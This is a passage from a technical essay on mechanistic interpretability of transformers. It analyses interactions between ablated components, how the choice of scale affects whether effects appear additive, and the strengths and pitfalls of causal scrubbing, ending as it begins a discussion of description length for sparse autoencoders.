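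The size of the interaction has a simple upper bound. Let δ_M be the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_R the difference in everything else in the residual stream at that point. Starting from the changed prompt, move the stream by s·δ_M + t·δ_R and call the resulting score g(s, t). The interaction is g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) + g(0, 0), which equals the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²g/∂s∂t over the square where s and t run from 0 to 1. It follows that

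|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_R‖ · K

where K is the largest curvature of the score, as a function of the stream, in the region between the four runs. A large interaction therefore needs a large change in the head, a large change in the rest, and later layers that bend between them. If the later layers are linear there, the interaction is zero. It is also zero if they respond to each change along a separate curve and add the results.

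The choice of prompts determines the first two factors and strongly affects the results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by pure effect and by patching effect, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. When the changed prompt only swapped the two names, agreement was 0.919. With three new names, it fell to 0.509 in the same model and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. In a task that changed one word from singular to plural, it was 0.996. So a head can look nearly additive or strongly interacting depending on the comparison prompt.

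Interactions are rare in *compiled* transformers, whose weights a compiler generates from a short program. Researchers test interpretability methods on these networks because they already know the program each one runs. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. The compiler gives each variable its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only where an operation combines the patched component with something else that the new prompt changes, for example by comparing two counts. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on most of these networks and still fail on a trained model.

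### Removing groups of parts

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who ablated heads both singly and in groups, found a circuit of 26 heads for identifying the indirect object. Three *name movers* copy the right name to the output, and two *negative name movers* push the output away from it. Eight *backup name movers* became important when the researchers removed the name movers. The other 13 heads act earlier, detecting the repeated name and directing the later heads away from it.

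Removing more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the 26 circuit heads lowered the score by about 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching all the heads did less damage than patching the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 1.44. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is the joint effect minus both separate effects, or about −2.52. The other heads help when the circuit is intact, but once it is patched they push the model towards the wrong name, so patching them as well raises the score by 1.08.

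The same researchers tested a second task in GPT-2 small, called Greater-Than. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. Earlier work had described the first four MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Ablating the MLPs in pairs gave these interactions:

| Pair | Interaction |
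|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 |

The negative values fit a chain, in which removing an early MLP spoils the input of a later one and leaves less for the second removal to damage. The positive values suggest that MLP 2 partly duplicates the work of MLPs 1 and 3. The damage is 0.374 from removing MLP 1 and 0.517 from removing MLP 2, but removing both does 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Scoring these MLPs one at a time would therefore underestimate their importance.

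Gong and colleagues measured the same kind of hidden importance in the indirect-object circuit with zero ablation, on prompts where the intact score was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of removing individual heads are nearly additive. Removing all 11 heads together has an effect 0.63 larger than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between the groups, 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, accounts for all of this excess, since the interactions within each group are slightly negative. Effects were approximately additive for random sets of the same size, so the number of heads removed does not by itself explain the excess.

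This seems at first to conflict with what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for individual backups. Most of the interaction with the group of name movers comes from two of the eight backups, L11H2 and L10H2. Removing L11H2 normally raises the score by 0.36, but removing it after the name movers lowers the score by 0.24, an interaction of 0.60. The interaction for L10H2 is 0.26, and the other six backups total about 0.20. Three of those six, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have interactions of at most 0.02 each, even though they are among the four backups that behave much like name movers and so seem the most likely substitutes.

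The findings are therefore compatible. The backups matter much more as a group once the name movers are removed, but the heads that change most are not the ones that most resemble name movers. The numbers should not match exactly, because the studies used different ablations and prompts, and the interaction between whole groups also includes terms for three or more heads. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 do have negative interactions with the rest of the model, as backups would. The name movers are not responsible for these interactions, and a total over the rest of the model does not identify which parts are.

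The name movers interact more strongly with the negative name movers than with the backups. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) replaced the activations of groups of heads in this circuit with their averages and found an interaction of 1.830 logits between the name movers and the negative name movers, 0.750 more than between the name movers and the backups. Replacing the activations with zeros instead reduced this gap to 0.413. After accounting for every pair, an interaction among all three groups remained, measuring 0.319 with averages and 0.601 with zeros.

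### Backup copies, chains and shared normalisation

Two copies of a simple part should produce a positive interaction. Gong and colleagues give an idealised example in which the main part has value q, the backup has value b, and the output is q + (1 − q)·b. While q is 1, changing b does nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero. Tests of single parts in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish b from an irrelevant part. Once q is removed, the output equals b. The interaction is +1, although each copy is a single number that can produce the output by itself.

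Real backups also respond when the parts they back up are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the backups' direct contribution to the score rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the score by a further 0.57. They then ranked every other head by how much its effect grew after the removal. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by ordinary single ablation. The 94% figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much they disturbed the output, which shows that the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

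Parts in series interact even when every operation is linear. Suppose A adds 1 to the residual stream, B reads that 1 and adds three times as much, and the output is the total, 4. Removing A lowers the output by 4, because B then has no input and adds nothing. Removing B lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 4. The interaction is the joint drop minus the two separate drops, or 4 − 4 − 3 = −3. If we hold B's output at 3 while removing A, the output falls by only 1, and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 3 = 0.

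In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) works out the corresponding error for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer. Treating them as independent ignores how the MLP's output changes when the head is removed. For small removals, this change is roughly the head's removed output multiplied by the local slope of the normalisation and the MLP, and the remaining error grows with the square of the removed output. Khemais also tested five instances of the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model than GPT-2 small, and found interactions between parts in different layers in three of them.

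In the indirect-object circuit, four heads direct attention away from the repeated name and nine heads detect it. All 36 pairs with one head from each group have negative interactions, as expected for a chain. But a chain can also produce a positive interaction if one of its parts lowers the score. Removing the negative name mover L10H7 raises the score by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if L8H6, an earlier head it depends on, is already missing. The interaction is therefore +0.63. A backup also produces a positive interaction, but neither of these heads substitutes for the other, so the sign alone does not reliably identify the mechanism.

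Normalisation can make parts interact when nothing else connects them. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, 2, 1 and 2, and a later layer reads only the third after it is divided by the vector's length. The length is 3, so the reading is 2/3, or about 0.667. Removing the first coordinate raises the reading to 0.894, removing the second raises it to 0.707, and removing both raises it to 1. The joint increase is 0.333 but the separate increases total only 0.268, so the first two coordinates interact even though the later layer doesn't read either of them.

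To estimate how much rescaling contributes to the backup heads' growth in importance, Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scales at their original values. The documented backups kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of it. Freezing the scales also reduced the growth of unrelated heads enough to make the backups stand out more clearly.

The largest set of measurements of how three parts interact comes from Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) chose eight sets of three SAE latents, most of them from the same biological pathway. He removed the latents singly, in pairs and all together, and measured how latents near the end of the model changed. In 94.1% of the 5,000 measurements of triple removals,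 the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. It was additive in 5.8% and larger than the sum in 0.14%, or seven measurements.

Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and has no logical gates that need several of these latents at once. The results do not support the second conclusion. A gate that needs all three inputs loses its whole output when any one is removed, so removing all three together has only a third of the summed effect of removing each alone. Such a gate would count as subadditive, like almost everything else in the experiment. The latents in each set also came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so they are in series, and overlapping effects are unsurprising even without redundancy.

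The scoring also favours subadditive results because it compares the size of the joint effect with the sum of the sizes of the single effects, ignoring their signs. Suppose removing one latent raises a later latent by 1, removing another lowers it by 1, and removing the third does nothing. If the effects are additive, the joint effect is 0 but the sum of the sizes is 2, so the result is scored as subadditive.

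Kendiukhov also reports that redundancy deepens as more latents are removed, because the joint effect fell from 74% of the sum of the individual effects for pairs to 59% for triples. But pairwise overlap alone would lower the ratio. If every pair had a ratio of 0.74 and all the effects had the same sign, the ratio for triples would be 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48 without any three-way interaction. The observed ratio of 0.59 is higher, so the three-way interaction is positive and partly offsets the pairwise overlap.

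### An interaction can depend on the output scale

Even with no backups, chains or normalisation, whether two parts interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. Let y = d(a + b), where d is a gain that multiplies a sum. Suppose d is 3 on some input and 2 on average, while a and b are each 1 on that input and 0 on average. The output is originally 6. Replacing d with its average lowers y by 2, to 4. Replacing a lowers it by 3, to 3, and replacing both d and a lowers it by 4, to 2. The separate drops add up to 5, so the interaction on the scale of y is 4 − 5 = −1.

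| Scale | Intact | d ablated | a ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| log₂ y | 2.58 | 2 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| −1/y | −0.167 | −0.25 | −0.333 | −0.5 | +0.083 |

All three scales put the four outputs in the same order, but the interaction is negative on one, zero on another and positive on the third. It is zero on the logarithmic scale because log y = log d + log(a + b).

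Whether two effects add can depend on the measure, and some researchers measure logits while others measure the loss. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and two parts each add 2 to the difference between their logits. The difference is 4 with both parts, 2 with one and 0 with neither, so the effects on the logits add exactly. The loss is 0.018 with both parts, 0.127 with one and 0.693 with neither. Removing one part therefore raises the loss by 0.109, while removing both raises it by 0.675, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Someone who looked only at the loss might conclude that the parts were backups for each other.

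Removing two parts together can raise the loss by more or less than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the contributions of 50 important SAE latents into a piece along the activations' main direction and a piece perpendicular to it, then totals the effects of removing them one latent at a time. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, removing the two pieces separately raises the loss by 0.686 and 1.545, a total of 2.231, while removing the whole contributions raises it by only 1.992. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the whole contributions raises the loss by 0.825, more than the total of 0.727 for the separate pieces. The paper notes that these effects need not add up because the loss is not a linear function.

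Psychologists have known about the problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer falls faster in one condition, but this doesn't establish that people forget faster there, because probability is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four curves that might relate probability to quality. With two of them, the information fades faster in that condition. With another it fades equally fast in both, and with the last it fades more slowly.

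Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call an interaction *removable* if it appears or disappears depending on the choice of scale. By Loftus's rule, only a *crossover* interaction survives every increasing change of scale. In a crossover, the order of the results for one variable depends on the other variable. For two ablations, if removing each part moves the score in the same direction whether or not the other part is present, some increasing scale makes the effects additive. No such scale exists if the direction reverses for either part. Nor does one exist if removing a part changes the score only when the other part is present, or only when it is absent, because a change of scale cannot make equal scores different.

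The measurements above include both kinds.

| Part removed | Other part | Cost while the other is present | Cost after the other is gone | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in the gain example | d | 3 | 2 | yes |
| MLP 2 in Greater-Than | MLP 1 | 0.517 | 0.733 | yes |
| the 8 backups | the name movers | 0.30 | 1.02 | yes |
| heads outside the circuit | the 26 circuit heads | 1.44 | −1.08 | no |
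| L10H7 | the name movers | −1.25 | 0.27 | no |
| L11H2 | the name movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | no |

The last column applies to the average scores. Rescaling scores with an increasing function preserves the order of two scores on the same prompt but can change the order of two averages, so a strict test would look for reversals on individual prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report half of the data this test needs for the heads outside the circuit. Removing those heads helped on 86% of prompts once the circuit was gone.

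The entry for the backups is surprising because their interaction is the best documented of all. The scores alone fit a different account, in which the name movers and backups contribute separately to some internal quantity and the output score levels off when that quantity is high. Removing either group would then barely lower the score, but removing both would lower it a lot. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) describes the general problem that additive effects measured on a curved scale can look like an interaction. Here, the evidence against this account comes from inside the network, where the backups' own contribution nearly tripled when the name movers were removed, and preventing that change lowered the score. Neither result depends on assuming that the score levels off.

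A check for reversals is only a complete test when each part has two states. Luce and Tukey (1964), in *Simultaneous conjoint measurement*, developed the general theory, which gives conditions under which the order of the results is enough to construct an additive scale. With three states per part, reversals are not the only obstacle. Suppose ablating A and B to different degrees gives these scores:

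| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A₂ | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| A₃ | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so no effect reverses, but an additive scale is impossible. Since 2 is more than 1, A₁ + B₂ would have to exceed A₂ + B₁. Since 7 is more than 6, A₂ + B₃ would have to exceed A₃ + B₂. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms leaves A₁ + B₃ greater than A₃ + B₁, but the table gives 3 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in five steps, but they only compared the backups as present or absent, so this test can't be applied to their experiment.

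An interaction that remains under every change of scale can still come from parts that are easy to separate. In the idealised backup example, q and b are independent copies. Removing b has no effect while q is present and an effect of 1 when q is absent, so no increasing scale makes the effects additive. In the linear chain, removing B has an effect of 3 while A is present and none once A is gone. Neither system contains an indivisible computation. The check rules out interactions that a choice of units could have created, but not those produced by backups or chains.

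The result can also depend on the values that replace the ablated parts, even when the function stays the same. In the gain example, y = d(a + b), so replacing both a and b with 0 makes y zero whatever d is. Removing d lowers y by 2 when a and b are intact but has no effect when they are ablated, and no change of scale removes that interaction. If a and b were each replaced with 0.5 instead, the outputs would be 6, 4, 3 and 2 again, and taking the logarithm would make the effects additive.

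## What does the loss left over under causal scrubbing show?

The size of an interaction can depend on the values that replace the ablated parts. Causal scrubbing takes those values from the network's own activations on other inputs, and an explicit hypothesis about how the network works determines which inputs are acceptable. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not change the average loss. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the method in 2022. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied it to two small transformers in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, and their best explanations still left some of the loss unexplained. The unexplained loss might come from a part of the network that cannot be split, but it could also have several more ordinary causes.

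### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the network's computation, whose nodes are operations such as attention heads and whose arrows run from each operation to those that use its output. Researchers may redraw this graph, for instance by splitting an MLP's output into its component along one direction plus a remainder, as long as the graph still gives the network's output on every input in the dataset. The second is a simpler graph whose nodes are quantities a person can understand. The third is a map that matches each node of the simpler graph to a node of the network's graph. Any part of the network outside the map is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

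Take the network that flags French contracts. Suppose someone proposes that part A represents whether a text is in French, part B represents whether it is a contract, and a final step D combines the two. Under this hypothesis part C, which also feeds into D, is irrelevant. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a text at random and note its correct label. Suppose it is a French poem, so the label is "no flag".
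2. Pick a second text on which D should have the same value. An English recipe will do, because the network should not flag that either.
3. For A, pick a text that matches the recipe in not being French, such as a German letter. For B, pick one that matches the recipe in not being a contract, such as a French song.
4. For C, pick any text at all.
5. Run A, B and C on their own texts, feed the results into D, and compute the loss using the label of the poem.

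The network never processes the poem itself. The scrubbed loss is the average over many such runs. A deeper hypothesis repeats the selection at every node, so each path through the network gets its own text. The most detailed hypothesis about one of the networks used up to 51 different inputs in a single run, according to *Causal scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the same work.

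Chan and colleagues prefer resampling activations to replacing them with zeros or averages because they want to test whether a part carries relevant information, and a resampled activation resembles what the later layers normally receive. They imagine a network that uses module M2 but switches to a spare module, M3, when M2's output is zero. Replacing M2's output with zero would make M2 look irrelevant. Replacing it with M2's output on another input would give the network the wrong information and reveal that it relies on M2.

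### How the score works

The usual score is the *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the untouched network. L_random is its loss after shuffling the labels so that they are unrelated to its outputs.

Suppose French contracts, other French texts, contracts in other languages, and all remaining texts are equally common, and the network always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 when its output matches the label and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 when it doesn't. The network flags a quarter of the texts, so shuffled labels differ from its output 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of the time.

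| Hypothesis | Share of wrong answers | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts matter | 0 | 0.105 | 100% |
| Only "in French" matters | 1/4 | 0.655 | 33% |
| Nothing matters | 3/8 | 0.929 | 0% |

In the middle row, B's activation comes from a random text, so the network is wrong on half of the French texts and none of the others.

A quarter of the texts are French contracts, so a guess that ignores the content could give every text a 1/4 chance of being one. This guess has a loss of 0.562, which would count as 45% recovered. The hypothesis that only French matters scores worse, even though it is half right, because the scrubbed network is still 90% confident when it is wrong, and confident errors raise the loss sharply. The score can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes it as useful for comparing losses but not very meaningful as a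 fraction.

### A network that checks parentheses

One of Redwood's networks had three layers with two attention heads each, and classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On randomly generated strings it was right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. Based on earlier work, the researchers thought the network used two tests. The count test checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test checks that, counting from right to left, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones.

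Their first hypothesis was that heads L1H0 and L2H0 pass the result of the count test to the output, and L2H1 passes the result of the horizon test. They then corrected the hypothesis and added detail about where these heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads carry the count test, one carries the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
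| The count heads rely on the first parenthesis and on L0H0 | 0.55 | 88% |
| L0H0 stores the share of opening parentheses along one direction | 0.53 | 88% |
| The horizon head combines separate checks at every position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with checks closer to what the network computes | 0.68 | 84% |
| The one-direction account and the closer checks together | 1.22 | 72% |

About 26% of the strings were balanced. Always guessing a 26% chance that a string is balanced gives a loss of 0.573, which is less than half the loss of the final hypothesis. That guess would score 87% on this scale. The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison.

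The final hypothesis still captures something, since the scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. The scrubbed network's loss is high because the original network is extremely confident. With shuffled labels, the original network is wrong on 39% of strings and has an average loss of 4.30, so each error adds about 11 to the total loss. Such errors on only one string in 20 would bring the average loss close to that of the constant guess.

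Small inaccuracies can also accumulate. L2H1 responds to evidence of imbalance at any position, and under the hypothesis with separate checks, each position gets its own randomly chosen string. If each of 40 positions had a 2% chance of carrying stray evidence, 55% of runs would contain some. In the experiment, the scrubbed network was so biased towards "unbalanced" that its loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

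Chan and colleagues note that the final loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of 0.53 and 0.68, the losses of the two hypotheses they combined. But both of those losses already include most of the 0.30 loss from a simpler hypothesis that the two share. The details that each hypothesis adds to the simpler one raise the loss above 0.30 by 0.23 and 0.38 separately, but by 0.92 together. That is more than their sum of 0.61, so their errors make each other worse.

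A hypothesis can leave out something important and still score almost as well. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced L0H0's output on the paths to the count heads with its output on a random string, and the score fell only from 88% to 84%. A score in the eighties is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis has the main mechanism right.

### Induction heads in a small language model

The other network was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Two of its heads, L1H5 and L1H6, looked like *induction heads*. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability of B when A appears again.

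An attention head forms a *query* at the current token and a *key* at each token it can attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query, and copies information, called the *value*, from them. In the standard account of induction, the query and value come directly from the tokens. The key comes from a head in layer 0 that copies information from the previous token, so when B follows A, B's key contains A and matches the query from the next A.

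The researchers tested this account on tokens after which induction is often useful. They set 0% at a loss of 0.213, which the model had when the outputs of the two induction heads came from another, randomly chosen text. The intact model's loss was 0.160. The parenthesis study used shuffled labels as its baseline instead, so we can't compare percentages between the two studies.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
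|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also include the average effect of every layer 0 head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave the most relevant layer 0 heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat some of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
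| Also distinguish typical from atypical attention in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first three columns show the score when the researchers scrubbed only that input to the induction heads.

The drop from 91% to 86% came from deliberately making the hypothesis more specific. The 91% version left several heads intact, so it specified little about how they work. The 86% version treated heads that attend to every copy of the current token as if they attended only to the current token itself. Making a hypothesis vaguer can raise its score. At the extreme, the hypothesis that everything matters permits no internal swaps, so it always scores 100%.

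The errors also interacted less as the hypothesis improved. In the standard account, the separate shortfalls for query, key and value add up to 80 percentage points, but scrubbing all three together gives a shortfall of only 65. In every later version, the sum is within three points of the joint shortfall. One would expect this if the network responds almost linearly to small errors.

In comments on *Causal scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later described its main contribution as the negative result that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed. The team gave up interpretability research a few months after that result. He also regretted thinking he could interpret the scores, and said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He suggested judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the model.

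### What else can cause the remaining loss?

Chan and colleagues identified the cause of the leftover loss in some cases. In the parenthesis network, the first hypothesis misdescribed the count heads, and adding the check for an opening parenthesis lowered the loss from 0.52 to 0.30. They also saw signs that L1H1 detects some failures of the horizon test and passes them on to a count head. The hypothesis treats the path between them as irrelevant, so scrubbing destroys information that the network uses.

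Noise in the network need not leave any loss behind. The appendix considers a neuron that has to estimate ax₁² + bx₂² but can only compute the square of a sum:

(cx₁ + dx₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂

The last term is interference between the two inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and symmetric around zero, replacing this term with its value from another example moves the errors to different examples but leaves their average size unchanged. The scrubbed loss then equals the original loss. The two losses can differ if another part of the network compensates for the interference, because after scrubbing the compensation no longer matches the error.

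Unnatural combinations of activations are harder to rule out. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can harm the network's performance. *Deletion* removes information the network needs. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which may make the network treat one input as another or may conflict with information from the other parts. They propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a part's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, measured against the intact model's predictions.

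This constant never gives a higher average loss than resampling from random inputs. Let g(v) be the average loss when the constant v replaces the part's output. Resampling picks v at random, so its loss is an average of g(v) over many values, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g that the best constant achieves. Suppose a part outputs +1 or −1 equally often, the network's answer is that output, and the loss is the squared error. Resampling gives the wrong sign half the time, for an average loss of 2, while the constant 0 gives a loss of 1. Both methods delete all the information the part carried about the input, so the extra loss of 1 under resampling comes entirely from spoofing.

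Li and Janson measured these losses for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 17.7% as much damage as resampling, so more than four-fifths of the resampling damage was spoofing. We don't know the share in Redwood's studies. Causal scrubbing replaces many activations at once, which creates more chances for conflict, but it often requires the replacement to come from an input that agrees on the relevant fact, which should reduce false information. Optimal ablation could also fail in the imagined network with the spare module, because M2 will look unimportant if the best constant for it is the one that activates M3.

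### Indivisible, or not yet divided?

Some loss could also remain because the computation really is indivisible. If the network uses some information as a unit, a hypothesis that splits it into pieces and resamples them independently may increase the loss however those pieces are labelled. But one failed hypothesis can't show that a computation is indivisible. The standard account of induction left 65% of the loss unexplained, and someone who stopped there might have concluded that the induction heads were irreducible. Better hypotheses reduced that to 11%, and the researchers said their last refinement would be easy to improve.

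To support a claim that a part is indivisible, researchers would have to search a stated class of equally specific hypotheses and find that every hypothesis that splits the part fails, while at least one that keeps it whole succeeds. That class is enormous because researchers can freely redraw the network's graph.

Chan and colleagues consider whether much of the thinking inside powerful AI systems is irreducibly complex, or whether understandable explanations exist but are impractical to find. Neither of their studies can distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers worked out their hypotheses by hand and did not search a defined class of hypotheses.

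### How false hypotheses pass

A high score can be misleading too. Suppose induction heads add 10 to the logit of the right answer, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. Chan and colleagues point out that a hypothesis including only the induction heads would appear to explain the total of 10, because the two omitted effects cancel.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* constructs a similar cancellation across inputs. The right answer is the sum of a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, and the network always returns the sum plus 2. Its absolute error is therefore always 2. Now consider the false hypothesis that the last number is irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces it at random:

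| Swap | Share of runs | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 replaced with the same number | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 replaced with −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 replaced with 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Scoring each input separately would show that half of the outputs have changed. A different loss can also expose the false hypothesis, since the swaps raise the mean squared error from 4 to 6. The example depends on the network making mistakes, because scrubbing cannot improve a perfect output.

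Scrubbing can even make a network look better than it is. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a network is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't compute. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The network maximizes its score by guessing on easy questions, which averages 0.5 points, and answering "I don't know" on hard ones. If half of the questions are hard, its average is 0.25.

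Suppose someone hypothesises that the network knows the correct answers to the hard questions. Scrubbing then replaces each hard question with another question that, under the hypothesis, should get the same answer from the network. Half of these replacements are easy questions on which the network guesses that bit, so half of the hard questions now earn 10 points. The average on hard questions rises from 0 to 5. On easy questions it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the replacements produce "I don't know". The overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. The knowledge that the hypothesis attributes to the network comes from the hypothesis itself, through the choice of which inputs to swap.

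In the parenthesis study, Chan and colleagues split the input to L2H1 at each position into four terms and sampled them from separate strings. Mixing the terms diluted the stray evidence of imbalance, which raised the score from 77% to 84% even though the hypothesis had become more specific. They don't regard this as a real improvement, because the new hypothesis also permits taking all the terms from one string, which brings the score back to 77%.

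One proposal is to let an adversary restrict the swaps in whatever way changes the result most. Shlegeris similarly suggested, in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, judging a hypothesis by the worst set of swaps it permits. This would catch the cancellation in the example with the sums. An unsolved problem with the adversarial method is that the original hypothesis and the adversary's may depend on different ways of redrawing the network, and there may be no way to combine them.

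Other participants suggested comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the intact network's on each input. The objection was that an explanation would then score worse for failing to reproduce random interference. The reply was that a mechanism with no average effect on the test data may still matter on other data. I think the direct comparison is more useful for deciding whether a part is divisible, because a change in the output shows that the discarded information mattered even if the average loss stays the same.

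A false hypothesis can also pass without any cancellation if it describes a different algorithm with the same outputs. If a hypothesis has a single node for "sorts the list", scrubbing cannot reveal which sorting algorithm the network uses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends making the hypothesis more specific. A hypothesis with separate nodes for the intermediate steps of one algorithm should fail if the network uses another.

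### Carrying information and adding it up

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) place causal scrubbing within a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. They treat the algorithm and the network as causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from others. An *interchange intervention* is activation patching applied to a variable in either model. Researchers make corresponding interventions in both models and check whether the outputs still correspond. The accuracy of the match is a graded measure of faithfulness.

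Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should not change the result, and it never compares the network's output with the simple graph's output. An interchange intervention can also make a change that should alter the answer, and check that the answer changes correctly. In the example with the sums, changing the last number would alter the network's output but not the false account's output, so the mismatch would be obvious.

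The theory allows a simplified account to merge several of the network's variables into one. It also allows translating the network into new variables first, so a part can be spread across many neurons. If an account with one merged variable succeeds, that therefore doesn't show the variable is indivisible, because a finer account might also succeed.

A successful account with two separate variables also does not show that their effects add. In the worked example, the hypothesis that A represents "in French" and B represents "a contract" recovered 100% of the loss, yet no sum g(a) + h(b) equals the flag. Scrubbing tests whether A carries any relevant information beyond the language of the text, and whether B carries any beyond the type of document, but it allows the final step to combine A and B in any way.

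The neuron that squares a sum passes causal scrubbing despite an interaction of −2cd·x₁x₂ between its inputs, because that interaction doesn't affect the average loss after resampling. The ideal weekday circle would also pass. Suppose the hypothesis is that each of the circle's two coordinates encodes the day of the week. Scrubbing might then combine one coordinate from a text about Monday with the other coordinate from a different text about Monday. Both texts are at the same point on the ideal circle, so nothing changes and the score is 100%, even though the separability index is 1.95 bits.

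A computation that is only a sum can also fail causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests a network that adds four digits in a fixed order against 24 hypotheses, one for each ordering of the digits. All 24 give the same total. Swapping the first two digits leaves no loss, but most of the other orderings leave some, because they assign the wrong partial sums to the network's intermediate steps.

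## When is one joint description shorter than separate descriptions of the parts?

Causal scrubbing measures how accurate a hypothesis is but not how complicated it is. Description length measures complexity by the number of bits needed to send a network's activations to another person at an agreed accuracy. A single description of two properties of the input may be shorter than two separate descriptions if the properties are related, but not if they are unrelated. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose, among equally accurate descriptions, the one that takes the fewest bits.

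Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this principle to SAEs using a *two-part code*. For every token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits, only once, the decoder, which is the SAE's table of directions that the receiver uses to turn the latents back into an approximate activation. The number of bits the decoder adds per token therefore shrinks as the dataset grows.

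### The cost of one token

Suppose L₀ of the D latents are active on a token. Naming one of them takes log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes another B bits, so

bits per token ≈ L₀ (B + log₂ D)

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways to send the activations of one layer of GPT-2, which have 768 coordinates, with B = 7.

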